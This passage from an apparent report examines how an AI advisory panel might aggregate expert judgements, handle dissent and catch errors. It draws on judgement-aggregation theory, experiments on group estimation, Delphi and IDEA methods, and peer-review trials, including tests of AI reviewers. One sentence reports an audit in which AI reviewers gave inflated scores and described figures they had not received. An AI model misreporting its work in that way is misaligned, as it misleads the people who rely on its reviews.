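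This holds only if the minority had a real hearing, which outsiders can't verify from the final text. The UN AI panel's unpaid members may also lack the time for long arguments before each annual report. To claim this kind of authority, the panel would have to publish its rules for handling dissent and some record showing that it followed them.

### When linked claims add up to a contradiction

Many claims in a report depend on one another, and a panel can agree on each of them without having a coherent view. Let A be the claim that companies are adopting AI quickly, and B the claim that companies which adopt AI hire fewer young workers. Let C be the claim that A and B are both true. Suppose a panel of 40 divides like this:

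| Members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | yes | yes | yes |
| 13 | yes | no | no |
| 13 | no | yes | no |
| **Result** | **27 to 13 for** | **27 to 13 for** | **26 to 14 against** |

Even if every member's views are consistent, a panel that votes on each sentence separately can publish two claims and also reject the statement that both are true.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges can find that there was a contract, and a different pair can find that the defendant's conduct would break it, while only one judge finds the defendant liable.

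List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that combine members' yes-or-no judgements into group judgements, work for any consistent opinions the members may hold, give every member equal weight, and treat every claim the same way. No such rule can guarantee that the group will take a position on every claim, avoid contradicting itself, and accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts.

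A small change to the example shows why. Remove one of the 14 members who accept everything, so that there are three groups of 13. A, B and "not C" now each have 26 supporters out of 39. A rule that treats all members and all claims alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group has rejected "not C" and must accept C, but C implies A, which it has also rejected. (For a group with an even number of members, the proof uses a tie.)

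A panel can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements, but each option has drawbacks. It could vote only on A and B and derive C from the results, as some courts do, but it would then publish a conclusion that 26 of its 40 members reject. Members may also disagree about which claims to vote on, since someone who is confident that C is false could treat that as a reason to doubt A or B. The panel could instead let the chair resolve contradictions, but this gives one person's judgement extra weight.

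Discussion sometimes removes the difficulty. Members may line up on a single scale, such as from least to most worried, with the supporters of each claim all at one end. The majority view of an odd-numbered panel is then the middle member's view on every claim. This could happen within one narrow topic, but it seems unlikely across the seven domains of the UN AI panel's first report.

The last practical option is to publish only claims that a large enough majority supports. For three linked claims, requiring support from more than two-thirds of members prevents contradiction. In a panel of 40, that means at least 27 members, so at most 13 oppose each published claim. Even if no one opposes more than one claim, that makes only 39 opponents, so at least one member accepts all three claims and they can't contradict each other. In the example, A and B pass with 27 votes each, and "not C" fails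 with 26. However, a reader who puts A and B together will still conclude C, which most of the panel rejects. The threshold also rises with the number of linked claims, and with 40 of them, each claim would need the support of all 40 members.

The theorem's premises hold only partly for a real panel. The theorem covers yes-or-no judgements, but a panel can also publish probabilities or counts. It can report without contradiction that 27 members accept A, 27 accept B and 14 accept both. Panels also do not usually vote on each sentence. However, they often divide chapters among separate groups of authors, which creates the same risk, because nobody may have asked all the members about the combined conclusion. A panel should therefore ask every member directly whether they accept the main conclusions of its summary, even if the members have already approved the chapters those conclusions rest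 on.

### Whether a panel should aim for consensus

Some scholars think advisers should stop trying to produce a single view. The science policy scholar Andy Stirling argued in *Keep it complex* (2010) that when knowledge is uncertain, experts should give "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out several reasonable interpretations and the assumptions each depends on. Politicians would then have to answer for choosing among them. In 2013 the geographer Mike Hulme questioned whether climate assessments need consensus to be authoritative and argued that they would do better to show disagreement openly.

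*Consensus in Science* (Solomon 2001) draws on historical cases in which science progressed without consensus. According to Miller, Solomon's wider theory is that researchers should divide among rival theories in proportion to each theory's successes, and that a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes. Solomon also studied the conferences at which the US National Institutes of Health tried to settle disputed medical questions. She found that they were usually held after researchers had largely agreed, so they did more to publicise a consensus than to create one.

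Stirling's argument suits the UN AI panel well, because a panel that sets out what follows from each set of assumptions leaves the choice to governments, as its mandate requires. Solomon's theory applies less directly because it is about how researchers should divide their effort. A panel's agreed text does not stop them from pursuing a rival theory unless funders treat the question as closed.

The case for a clear joint message comes largely from climate change. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, explains that scientific organisations issued consensus statements to correct a public impression that climate scientists were seriously divided. Companies had encouraged that impression by funding and promoting contrary studies. Hawks cites research in which many people became more receptive to a scientific idea when told it reflected a consensus, though a few vocal dissenters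 can make such statements look like attempts to silence debate. Experiments on how readers understand dissent can test these effects. But the argument also assumes that the field already agrees and the public doesn't know it, which those experiments can't establish. This was true of human-caused warming and is true of some claims about AI, but where researchers are divided, a joint message would create a false impression.

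Manufactured dissent is a harder problem, because a panel that promises to print every objection gives interested parties a reason to supply them. The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann accept that some dissent does harm, but in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) they argue against trying to identify and suppress it. They find no reliable test for separating bad dissent from good. A dissenter's motives are hard to establish, and someone with a financial interest may still be right. Attacks on dissenters can also discourage honest scientists from raising concerns. In their view, dissent does the most damage where the public already has reason to distrust scientists, or where people assume that policy must wait until all scientists agree. They therefore recommend making science more trustworthy and openly discussing the values behind a policy.

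A panel cannot follow this advice completely, because it has limited space and must choose which objections to print. But it can choose them without judging anyone's motives. It can print an objection with the evidence for it, the number of members who hold it and any interests they have declared. A minority view held by members is also harder to manufacture than one sent in from outside, but it can be done, because members can have commercial ties too.

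Dryzek (2006) suggests that people can keep their different values, beliefs and preferences while reaching a "meta-consensus" about them. For a panel, this could mean agreeing on which explanations of a finding are reasonable and what evidence would be needed to choose between them, without agreeing on which is right. Research funders could use such a text to decide what to study next. This approach would also avoid reaching agreement by leaving out the disputed part, as the climate panel did with some ice-sheet loss in its 2007 sea-level projections. But members could argue just as hard over which views count as reasonable.

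### Whether visible dissent makes agreement more credible

Experts often hide disagreements because they expect to lose credibility by showing them. Dellsén argues that, for a reader who can't judge the evidence, experts' disagreement on some questions can be a reason to trust them where they agree. A group that agrees on poorly supported theories probably has low standards for agreement, so it will tend to agree on other things too. If a group openly disagrees on several questions, its standards are probably higher, and its agreement on another question is stronger evidence.

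Dellsén proves that the argument works, in terms of probability, exactly when experts who agree on a theory are more likely to disagree on other questions if the theory is justified than if it is not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that an agreed finding is justified, and expects the experts to disagree on other questions 80% of the time if it is justified and 40% of the time if it isn't. If the experts do disagree on other questions, the reader should raise the 70% to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 82%. If they agree about everything, the reader should lower it to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18), or about 44%.

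The condition is plausible for scientists who disagree because the evidence is incomplete, but less so for panel members who disagree because their employers or governments have different interests. That kind of disagreement reveals little about their standards of evidence. The questions must also belong to the same field, so a dispute about AI and employment would do little to support an agreed finding about computer security. Dellsén concludes that the experts' evidence justifies the agreed theory, not that the theory is true. Careful experts who rely on the same misleading literature can disagree on many questions and still all be wrong about the one on which they agree.

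Dissent can also concern the agreed claim itself. Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that for a layperson, wide agreement with some dissent is often stronger evidence than unanimity. The paper's example is human-caused global warming, which about 97% of climate scientists endorse. Miller's arithmetic helps explain why unanimity might look suspicious. If 100 scientists each have a 95% chance of believing a claim, independently of one another, all 100 will believe it less than 1% of the time, while at least 90 will do so about 99% of the time. By the same calculation, 40 panel members would be unanimous only about 13% of the time. Frequent unanimity on difficult questions would suggest that the members were influencing one another or accepting sentences they did not believe.

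Neither argument helps readers if the panel edits out its disagreements. If readers know that the panel publishes only what nobody blocks, they can't tell whether a report without dissent comes from careful experts who agreed or from divided experts who found wording they could all tolerate. The published dissent also has to be genuine. If the panel added a few harmless disagreements to look rigorous, readers would soon be right to ignore any dissent it published.

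## Experiments on how groups of experts reach a joint judgement

Experts who discuss a question may correct one another's mistakes or spread them. Researchers can measure which happens by giving groups questions with known answers and comparing their accuracy before and after they communicate. Results differ on whether open discussion helps, but much of the difference can be explained. Researchers have also tested procedures meant to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting the influence of loud or famous members.

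### Facts that groups fail to share

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to test whether a committee uses everything its members know. They divide the facts among the members so that nobody can identify the best choice alone. Suppose four experts must decide which of two safety tests for AI models, A or B, is more reliable. All four know the same three points in favour of A, but each knows only one, different point of the four in favour of B. Each expert therefore arrives preferring A, although the group's combined knowledge favours B.

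Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies spanning 25 years. Groups mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only one member knew, a difference of two standard deviations. They were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

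Two experiments that compared individuals with real groups suggested that almost half of groups would still choose wrongly after hearing all the relevant facts, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they already have. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups in free discussion. They also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to act on the decision.

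An expert on AI in African languages may be the only person on a panel who knows that a safety test fails in Swahili. If the panel begins with open discussion, its members will probably spend most of the time on results they have all read. If it instead asked each member and each consulted network for written evidence before the meeting, everyone would see the unshared facts while still forming their opinions.

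### Seeing other people's estimates

Open discussion mixes facts, arguments and social pressure. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, isolated the effect of seeing other people's numerical answers by not letting participants talk. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual answers or, in the control condition, no information about the others' answers.

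After students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group's collective answer did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the group's range of answers than before, so someone who relied on that range would have been more likely to miss the truth.

The individual students did become more accurate on average, as a reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed. But if a government had consulted the group, the answer would have been no better than before, and the students would have been more confident in it.

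Becker, Brackbill and Centola tested larger groups in 2017 and varied who could see whose answers. They recruited 1,360 people online for tasks such as estimating the calories in a plate of food. Some participants joined networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of contacts. Others joined networks of the same size in which one person, chosen at random, had far more contacts than the rest. Participants gave an estimate, then twice saw the average of their contacts' estimates and revised their own. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

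| Who could see whom | Change in the error of the group's average |
|---|---|
| Everyone had equal contacts | Fell 10% |
| One central person, whose first estimate pulled the group towards the truth | Fell 43% |
| One central person, whose first estimate pulled the group away from the truth | Rose 19% |
| No contact | No significant change |

The networks with equal contacts improved because people who started out more accurate changed their answers less, and so had more influence on the others. In the centralized networks, the central person's estimate mattered much more than this influence of accurate people, and the groups did not reliably improve. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralization as the main network property that governs how accurate a crowd's average is. However, equal contacts do not guarantee a more accurate average. In a later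 experiment on financial forecasting, individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not detectably improve.

### Debates in small groups

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), Navajas, Niella and colleagues let people exchange reasons as well as numbers. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

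Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first answers of 1,400 people. On questions that nobody had discussed, second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so a second try alone does not explain the improvement. In a follow-up with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments and reasoning together, and gave much lower ratings to averaging their numbers.

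After debate, one group's answer was no better than the average of five people who had answered alone, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Debate gave an advantage only when the researchers combined answers from several groups. The average of five people's second answers, one from each of five groups, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Opinions within each group converged, as they had in Zurich, but the groups moved further apart, so averaging across them still cancelled out many errors.

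A panel of 40 could split into eight groups of five, have each group record an answer before conferring with the others, and average the eight answers. Averaging would help less if all the groups relied on the same studies, because it would not remove the errors they shared.

### Why the results conflict

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, argue that discussion can make a group's estimate more or less accurate. Even in a committee with no official centre, a person who talks more or argues more persuasively than the others can become its centre. If such people are no more accurate than anyone else, the group is in effect following someone picked at random. Discussion will then usually improve accuracy when most members' first estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth, and usually reduce it otherwise.

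Suppose five experts estimate the percentage of a country's companies that use AI at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 80. Their average is 30. The expert who said 15 dominates the discussion and ends up with 40% of the influence, while the other four, whose average is 33.75, share the remaining 60%. The group's new estimate is

0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 33.75 = 26.25.

The discussion reduces the group's error from 8 points to about 4 if the true figure is 22, but raises it from 10 points to about 14 if the true figure is 40. Four of the five experts gave estimates below the average, so a randomly chosen dominant member would probably have pulled the group's estimate down whatever the true figure was.

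Becker and colleagues compared discussion with numerical exchange among 4,000 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Half the groups discussed a question in a chat room for three minutes. The others spent the same time viewing each other's estimates and revising their own. Chat improved the group's average in 54% of trials and numerical exchange in 45%, and neither figure clearly differed from chance. But chat improved the average in 69% of trials when most first estimates were on the same side of the group's average as the true answer, and in only 40% when they were not. The majority's position made little difference to the results of numerical exchange.

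The most talkative person's first estimate also predicted whether a chat group would improve. Talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. The experiment was too small to show that more unequal conversations had stronger effects, which makes that part of the explanation less certain.

A real panel does not know whether the truth is above or below its average, but the pattern of first estimates offers a clue. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Unequal influence tended to help when a few people had given extremely high estimates and to harm when the estimates were spread more evenly. A few extreme estimates can pull an average far from the truth, and a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one.

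A panel that expects extreme answers can report the median, which is simpler than relying on a dominant member to pull the group back. On the Zurich question about murders, the true number was 198, the average of the first estimates was 838, and the median was 170. The median was closer to the truth than the average on five of the six questions.

These findings reconcile most of the experiments. The Zurich students saw each other's estimates but not the reasons behind them, so they had little new information with which to correct a shared mistake. The networks studied in 2017 did well when influence was evenly spread. At the public event, people could debate their reasons, and the researchers then averaged the answers of separate groups, so no one person could sway the whole crowd.

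### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method to let experts learn from each other without meeting. It usually works as follows:

1. A coordinator sends all the experts the same questions, and they answer privately.
2. The coordinator sends back a summary of the answers without names, such as the median and the range, sometimes with the experts' reasons.
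3. The experts reconsider and answer again, for as many rounds as the coordinator has planned.
4. The coordinator combines the final answers, usually as a mean or median.

Experts in a Delphi group answer anonymously, so rank should matter less than in a meeting. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of answers from people who had no contact with each other. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. These counts do not measure the size of the gains, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is better than other structured procedures.

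Laboratory versions of Delphi often differ from what its inventors intended, and Rowe (2001) points to differences in who takes part and what feedback they receive. A student who learns only that the median is 40% has less basis for revising an estimate than an expert who also reads why someone answered 5%. Rowe and Wright think that a well-run Delphi might therefore do better than the laboratory versions. This is plausible, but few studies have tested it. *Delphi Critique* had earlier objected that conventional Delphi studies did not meet many of the professional standards for experiments and questionnaires.

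Anonymity also does not protect a group from a mistake that most of its members find convincing. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a Delphi-style procedure on questions that suggest a compelling wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Groups in the tests could easily settle on the wrong answer even though anyone could have worked out the right one. Participants who began by saying they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently wrong, which gives a panel a reason to include "I don't know" as an option in its questionnaires.

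### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol combines private answers with direct discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out how to run it:

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and a level of confidence that the truth lies in the range.
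2. The experts see everyone's answers without names and discuss why they differ, with the help of a facilitator.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The facilitator averages the second answers.

The experts never have to agree. They discuss the question to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and an expert who remains unpersuaded can repeat their first answer without having to defend it in public.

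*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on real forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, which estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second estimate improved both. Discussion also helped to remove ambiguity from the questions, which would be particularly useful to a panel whose members come from many disciplines. Because all eight groups used the protocol, the test doesn't show whether it works better than an ordinary committee meeting.

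### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. Each expert answers every question with a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The experts then do the same for the questions the organisers want answered.

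Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the Classical Model gives each expert two scores, which together determine the expert's weight. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities match what turned out to be true. The information score rewards narrower estimates. An expert who always gives very wide ranges will score badly on information even if the ranges contain the true values, and narrow ranges that miss the true values will lower the calibration score.

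The method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis, in the words of Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten test questions, and only four of the ranges contain the true answer. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the truth, a result at least that bad would happen about once in 6,800 attempts. The organisers would conclude that the expert is overconfident and give that expert's other answers little or no weight.

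Experts are often overconfident. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one application.

That comparison favours the method, because it tests the weights on the same questions used to set them. A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and checks them on others. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 by removing one test question at a time, and did not find that performance weights clearly outperformed equal weights. Cooke disputes such tests in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013), because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's score on the remaining questions. The expert then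 receives extra weight on the question he or she answered badly.

Other researchers have since used many different subsets of the questions to set the weights, then tested the weights on the remaining questions. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* presents results for 62 studies that favour performance weighting, though the figures come from Cooke. The 33 studies were also small, averaging about ten experts and eleven test questions each, so splitting the questions leaves few either for setting the weights or for checking them. The evidence now leans towards performance weighting, but its advantage on new questions is less certain than the 32 wins out of 33 suggest.

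An AI panel would have trouble finding good test questions. It could ask members to predict the results of model evaluations they have not yet seen, but members who do this well may not be good at estimating how AI will affect employment in ten years. Weighting answers by test scores could also give a few members most of the influence, which governments might not accept in a panel whose members are formally equal. The panel could avoid that dispute by publishing the equally weighted result and using the test questions only to show members how overconfident they are.

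### From quizzes to a scientific report

Most of the participants in these experiments were students, online workers or members of the public. They spent a few minutes on questions with numerical answers and usually had nothing to gain from agreeing. Lorenz and colleagues cite the climate panel's work as an example of deliberation about facts, but they did not let their own participants deliberate. They also designed their experiment to exclude authority and group pressure, both of which a panel member may face for three years.

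Becker and colleagues suggest that status and group norms may concentrate influence more strongly in organisations than talkativeness did in their chat rooms, so discussion could be riskier for a panel than for anonymous strangers. But scientists from different fields have more knowledge to exchange than people guessing the height of a tower, so they could also gain more from discussion. The quiz results indicate the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

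None of these experiments tested a group that worked across several languages. If a panel discusses its findings in English, fluent speakers will probably talk more, and the chat experiment found almost no link between talking more and being accurate. Written answers would give less fluent members time to prepare and as much space as everyone else. The panel would still need to check that members understood each question the same way.

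AI could help with translation and summaries, but researchers have only begun to study how it affects a group's judgement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used small groups of human judges and mixed groups of humans and AI. The result in its title is a reason not to treat a weaker model as another panel member. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) warns that AI can also make a group's ideas more alike. A panel that used a model to summarise members' comments would therefore need to let each member check that the summary had kept their objections.

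Delphi, IDEA and performance weighting all produce numerical estimates. Their largest gap is that none of them produces wording that 40 people will accept. They are still useful for the factual claims underneath the wording. Before writing that AI is "likely" to reduce entry-level hiring, members could privately estimate the change by a stated date, discuss their reasons and estimate again. The drafters could then choose words that match the second estimates, and publish the range of the first ones to show how far apart members were before the discussion.

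## Experiments on how well reviewers catch errors

A panel depends on outside reviewers to find the mistakes its members have missed in a draft. Scientific journals rely on peer reviewers in the same way, and some have tested how well this works by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers reported. The average reviewer reported about a third of them or fewer. Several reviewers together find many more, unless they all overlook the same kind of mistake.

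### Planted errors at medical journals

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had already accepted and, with its authors' consent, inserted eight errors, such as inconsistent statistics and a misinterpreted finding. About 221 reviewers returned reports, according to Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (2026), which covers 52 experiments on peer review. Godlee and her colleagues had divided the reviewers into groups to test whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports helped them catch errors. Neither made a detectable difference, and the groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 of the eight errors per reviewer.

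*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers over several months, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They were best at spotting biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns participants to groups. They often missed errors about the context of the study, which is worrying for an assessment because its reviewers must judge how each study fits with the rest of the literature.

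*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) found that training helped reviewers only briefly. After reviewing the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others received a self-teaching package. On the second paper, the self-taught reviewers found 3.14 major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. About six months after the training, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports.

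These counts probably understate what reviewers can find, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to go on. One participant in a BMJ experiment wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted. In another trial from 1998, which Boudreau also describes, 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal read an invented study of a migraine treatment. They missed 68% of its ten major errors on average, yet only 15 reviewers recommended accepting it. A journal can make the right decision with an incomplete list of faults, but an assessment panel needs to hear about every fault because it will publish its report anyway.

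How many errors reviewers catch also depends on what a paper concludes. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a trial in which 210 reviewers read one of two versions of the same medical study. They found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments than in the one with a positive result. In a smaller experiment from 1977, about 71% of reviewers noticed a planted contradiction when the results went against the paper's hypothesis, but only about 31% did when the results supported it. Reviewers who all expect the same finding may therefore miss the same mistakes.

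### How detection grows with more reviewers

Reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or about 29%. If reviewers work independently and every error is equally easy to notice, the chance that *n* reviewers all miss an error is 0.71 to the power *n*. Three reviewers together would then find about 64% of the errors, and ten about 97%.

Suppose that three of the nine errors are of a kind that nobody in the group notices. To average 2.58 errors, each reviewer must find each of the other six 43% of the time. The average per reviewer is the same as before, but the group can never find more than six errors.

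| Number of reviewers | Errors found if all nine are equally noticeable | Errors found if everyone misses the same three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% |
| 5 | 82% | 63% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 67% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, going from ten to twenty of them catches almost no additional errors. Adding one person from another field, who notices each of the three hidden errors half the time, would raise the share found by ten reviewers from 66% to 83%. This is the problem of correlated errors again, and a panel can't detect it from individual performance, because individual reviewers catch 29% of the errors whether or not they share a blind spot.

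### Two committees for the same paper

Planted errors are artificial, but two large experiments used real papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The figures in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) show that the 2014 committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%. Excluding the 118 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews raises that share to 27%. Committees that accepted the same proportion of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35% of the 882. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers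 that the other accepted.

Much of this disagreement was about merit. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marked, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to one reviewer. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about the papers on which they had disagreed, the members described the paper as borderline in 48% of their answers. Reviewers of an assessment do not have to decide whether a paper is exciting enough for a conference, so these disagreement rates would not apply to them.

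Some results are more relevant to checking a report. In some of the split decisions, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or earlier research that the paper closely resembled. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, and whether anyone did depended heavily on who read the paper. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

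Agreement between review committees does not prove that their decisions are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by both choosing the papers with the most references. They add that when errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that the same type of paper is not rejected every time.

### AI systems as reviewers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI. Researchers have begun to test AI reviewers with planted errors as well.

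For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while together they caught 93. Combining different models caught additional errors, but running the same model three times did not. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Human reviewers did not read the same papers, so the 71% can't be compared directly with the BMJ reviewers' 29%. Companies have released newer models since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date.

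Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Some were misrepresented citations, such as a sentence that reversed the conclusion of the study it cited, which are among the most important errors to catch in an assessment of existing research. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, was the only one that always had to retrieve and read the cited papers. It caught 47% of the misrepresented citations in the astrophysics papers, and no other system caught more than 27%. In the machine-learning papers, Skepthical caught 53%, while three systems without that requirement caught 58% to 60%, apparently because the underlying models had better knowledge of that literature. A panel that uses AI to check chapters on farming or employment should therefore make sure that the system reads the cited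 studies.

In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. This variation between models may help explain why *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reported much worse results. The AI reviewers in that audit failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received.

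AI reviewers also report problems that do not exist. Most systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered papers, and objections to the mathematics were the main source of false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. If a panel received 500 comments of that quality, about 90 would be wrong, and someone with the right expertise would have to find them.

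The same scientists' ratings suggest that AI reviewers work better as an addition to a human panel than as a replacement for it. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less new criticism than a second human does. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a study of graduate students' data projects, found that AI caught technical errors that human reviewers often overlooked but was worse than they were at interpreting the statistics and at criticism that required knowledge of the subject.

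It is less clear whether AI helps human reviewers find errors. A randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, gave reviewers automated feedback on their reviews. About 27% of those who received it revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which version was which judged them more informative (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026)). The feedback did not affect how many papers the conference accepted (*AI for Auto-Research* (2026)). *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites another experiment in which AI reduced reviewers' workload without significantly improving their reviews. These results do not show whether the reviewers found more genuine errors.

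*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial of how well reviewers catch errors. Participants will submit their own review before they see any AI feedback, and the researchers will count the major problems they find and the mistaken objections they raise. A panel could already ask its reviewers to write their own review before consulting a model. If many of them consult the same model first, they may all miss the errors that model misses.

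### Checking an assessment claim by claim

None of these trials planted errors in an assessment, so their detection rates are only a rough guide. A panel's reviewers don't decide whether to accept the draft, which removes one reason to stop early. But an assessment is much longer than a journal paper, and few reviewers will check all of it. They also have to notice studies that the draft leaves out, and every AI system in Litvak's test missed the omissions. A human reviewer is likely to notice a missing study only if they already know the literature well.

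Recruiting more reviewers helps less if they all read the same pages. Suppose a draft makes 100 claims and 50 reviewers each check ten of them, for 500 checks in total. If the panel assigns five reviewers to each claim, and each has a 29% chance of noticing an error, they will find about 82% of the errors. If the reviewers choose for themselves, 20 prominent claims might get 21 checks each and the other 80 only one each. They would then find nearly every error in the prominent claims but only 29% of those elsewhere, or about 43% overall if errors are equally common in every claim. Errors in the neglected claims can matter, as the climate panel discovered when a mistake about Himalayan glaciers got through its review.

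Assignment also lets a panel match each claim to someone who knows the evidence. Boudreau describes a trial published in 2007 in which a Spanish medical journal added a statistical reviewer to some papers and suggested a reporting checklist to the reviewers of others. On a 36-item quality scale, papers with a statistical reviewer improved by about 5.5 points more than papers without one. The checklist alone made almost no difference, perhaps because reviewers could ignore it. Specific tasks may work better when reviewers have to complete them. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online tool that guided them through particular items detected poor reporting of clinical trials more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

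The experiment most like a review of a panel's assessment involved 400 systematic reviews and similar summaries of research at three BMJ journals. For half of them, editors also invited a librarian or other specialist in literature searches to review the paper. The rejection rate for these papers was 13.8 percentage points higher, but the revised papers did not report their searches detectably better, and the researchers saw no measurable benefit. Boudreau disagrees, arguing that the specialists may have exposed weak searches and led editors to reject the worst papers, which would hide any improvement among the rest. A panel can't reject its own report, but it could rewrite a section whose search had missed important studies.

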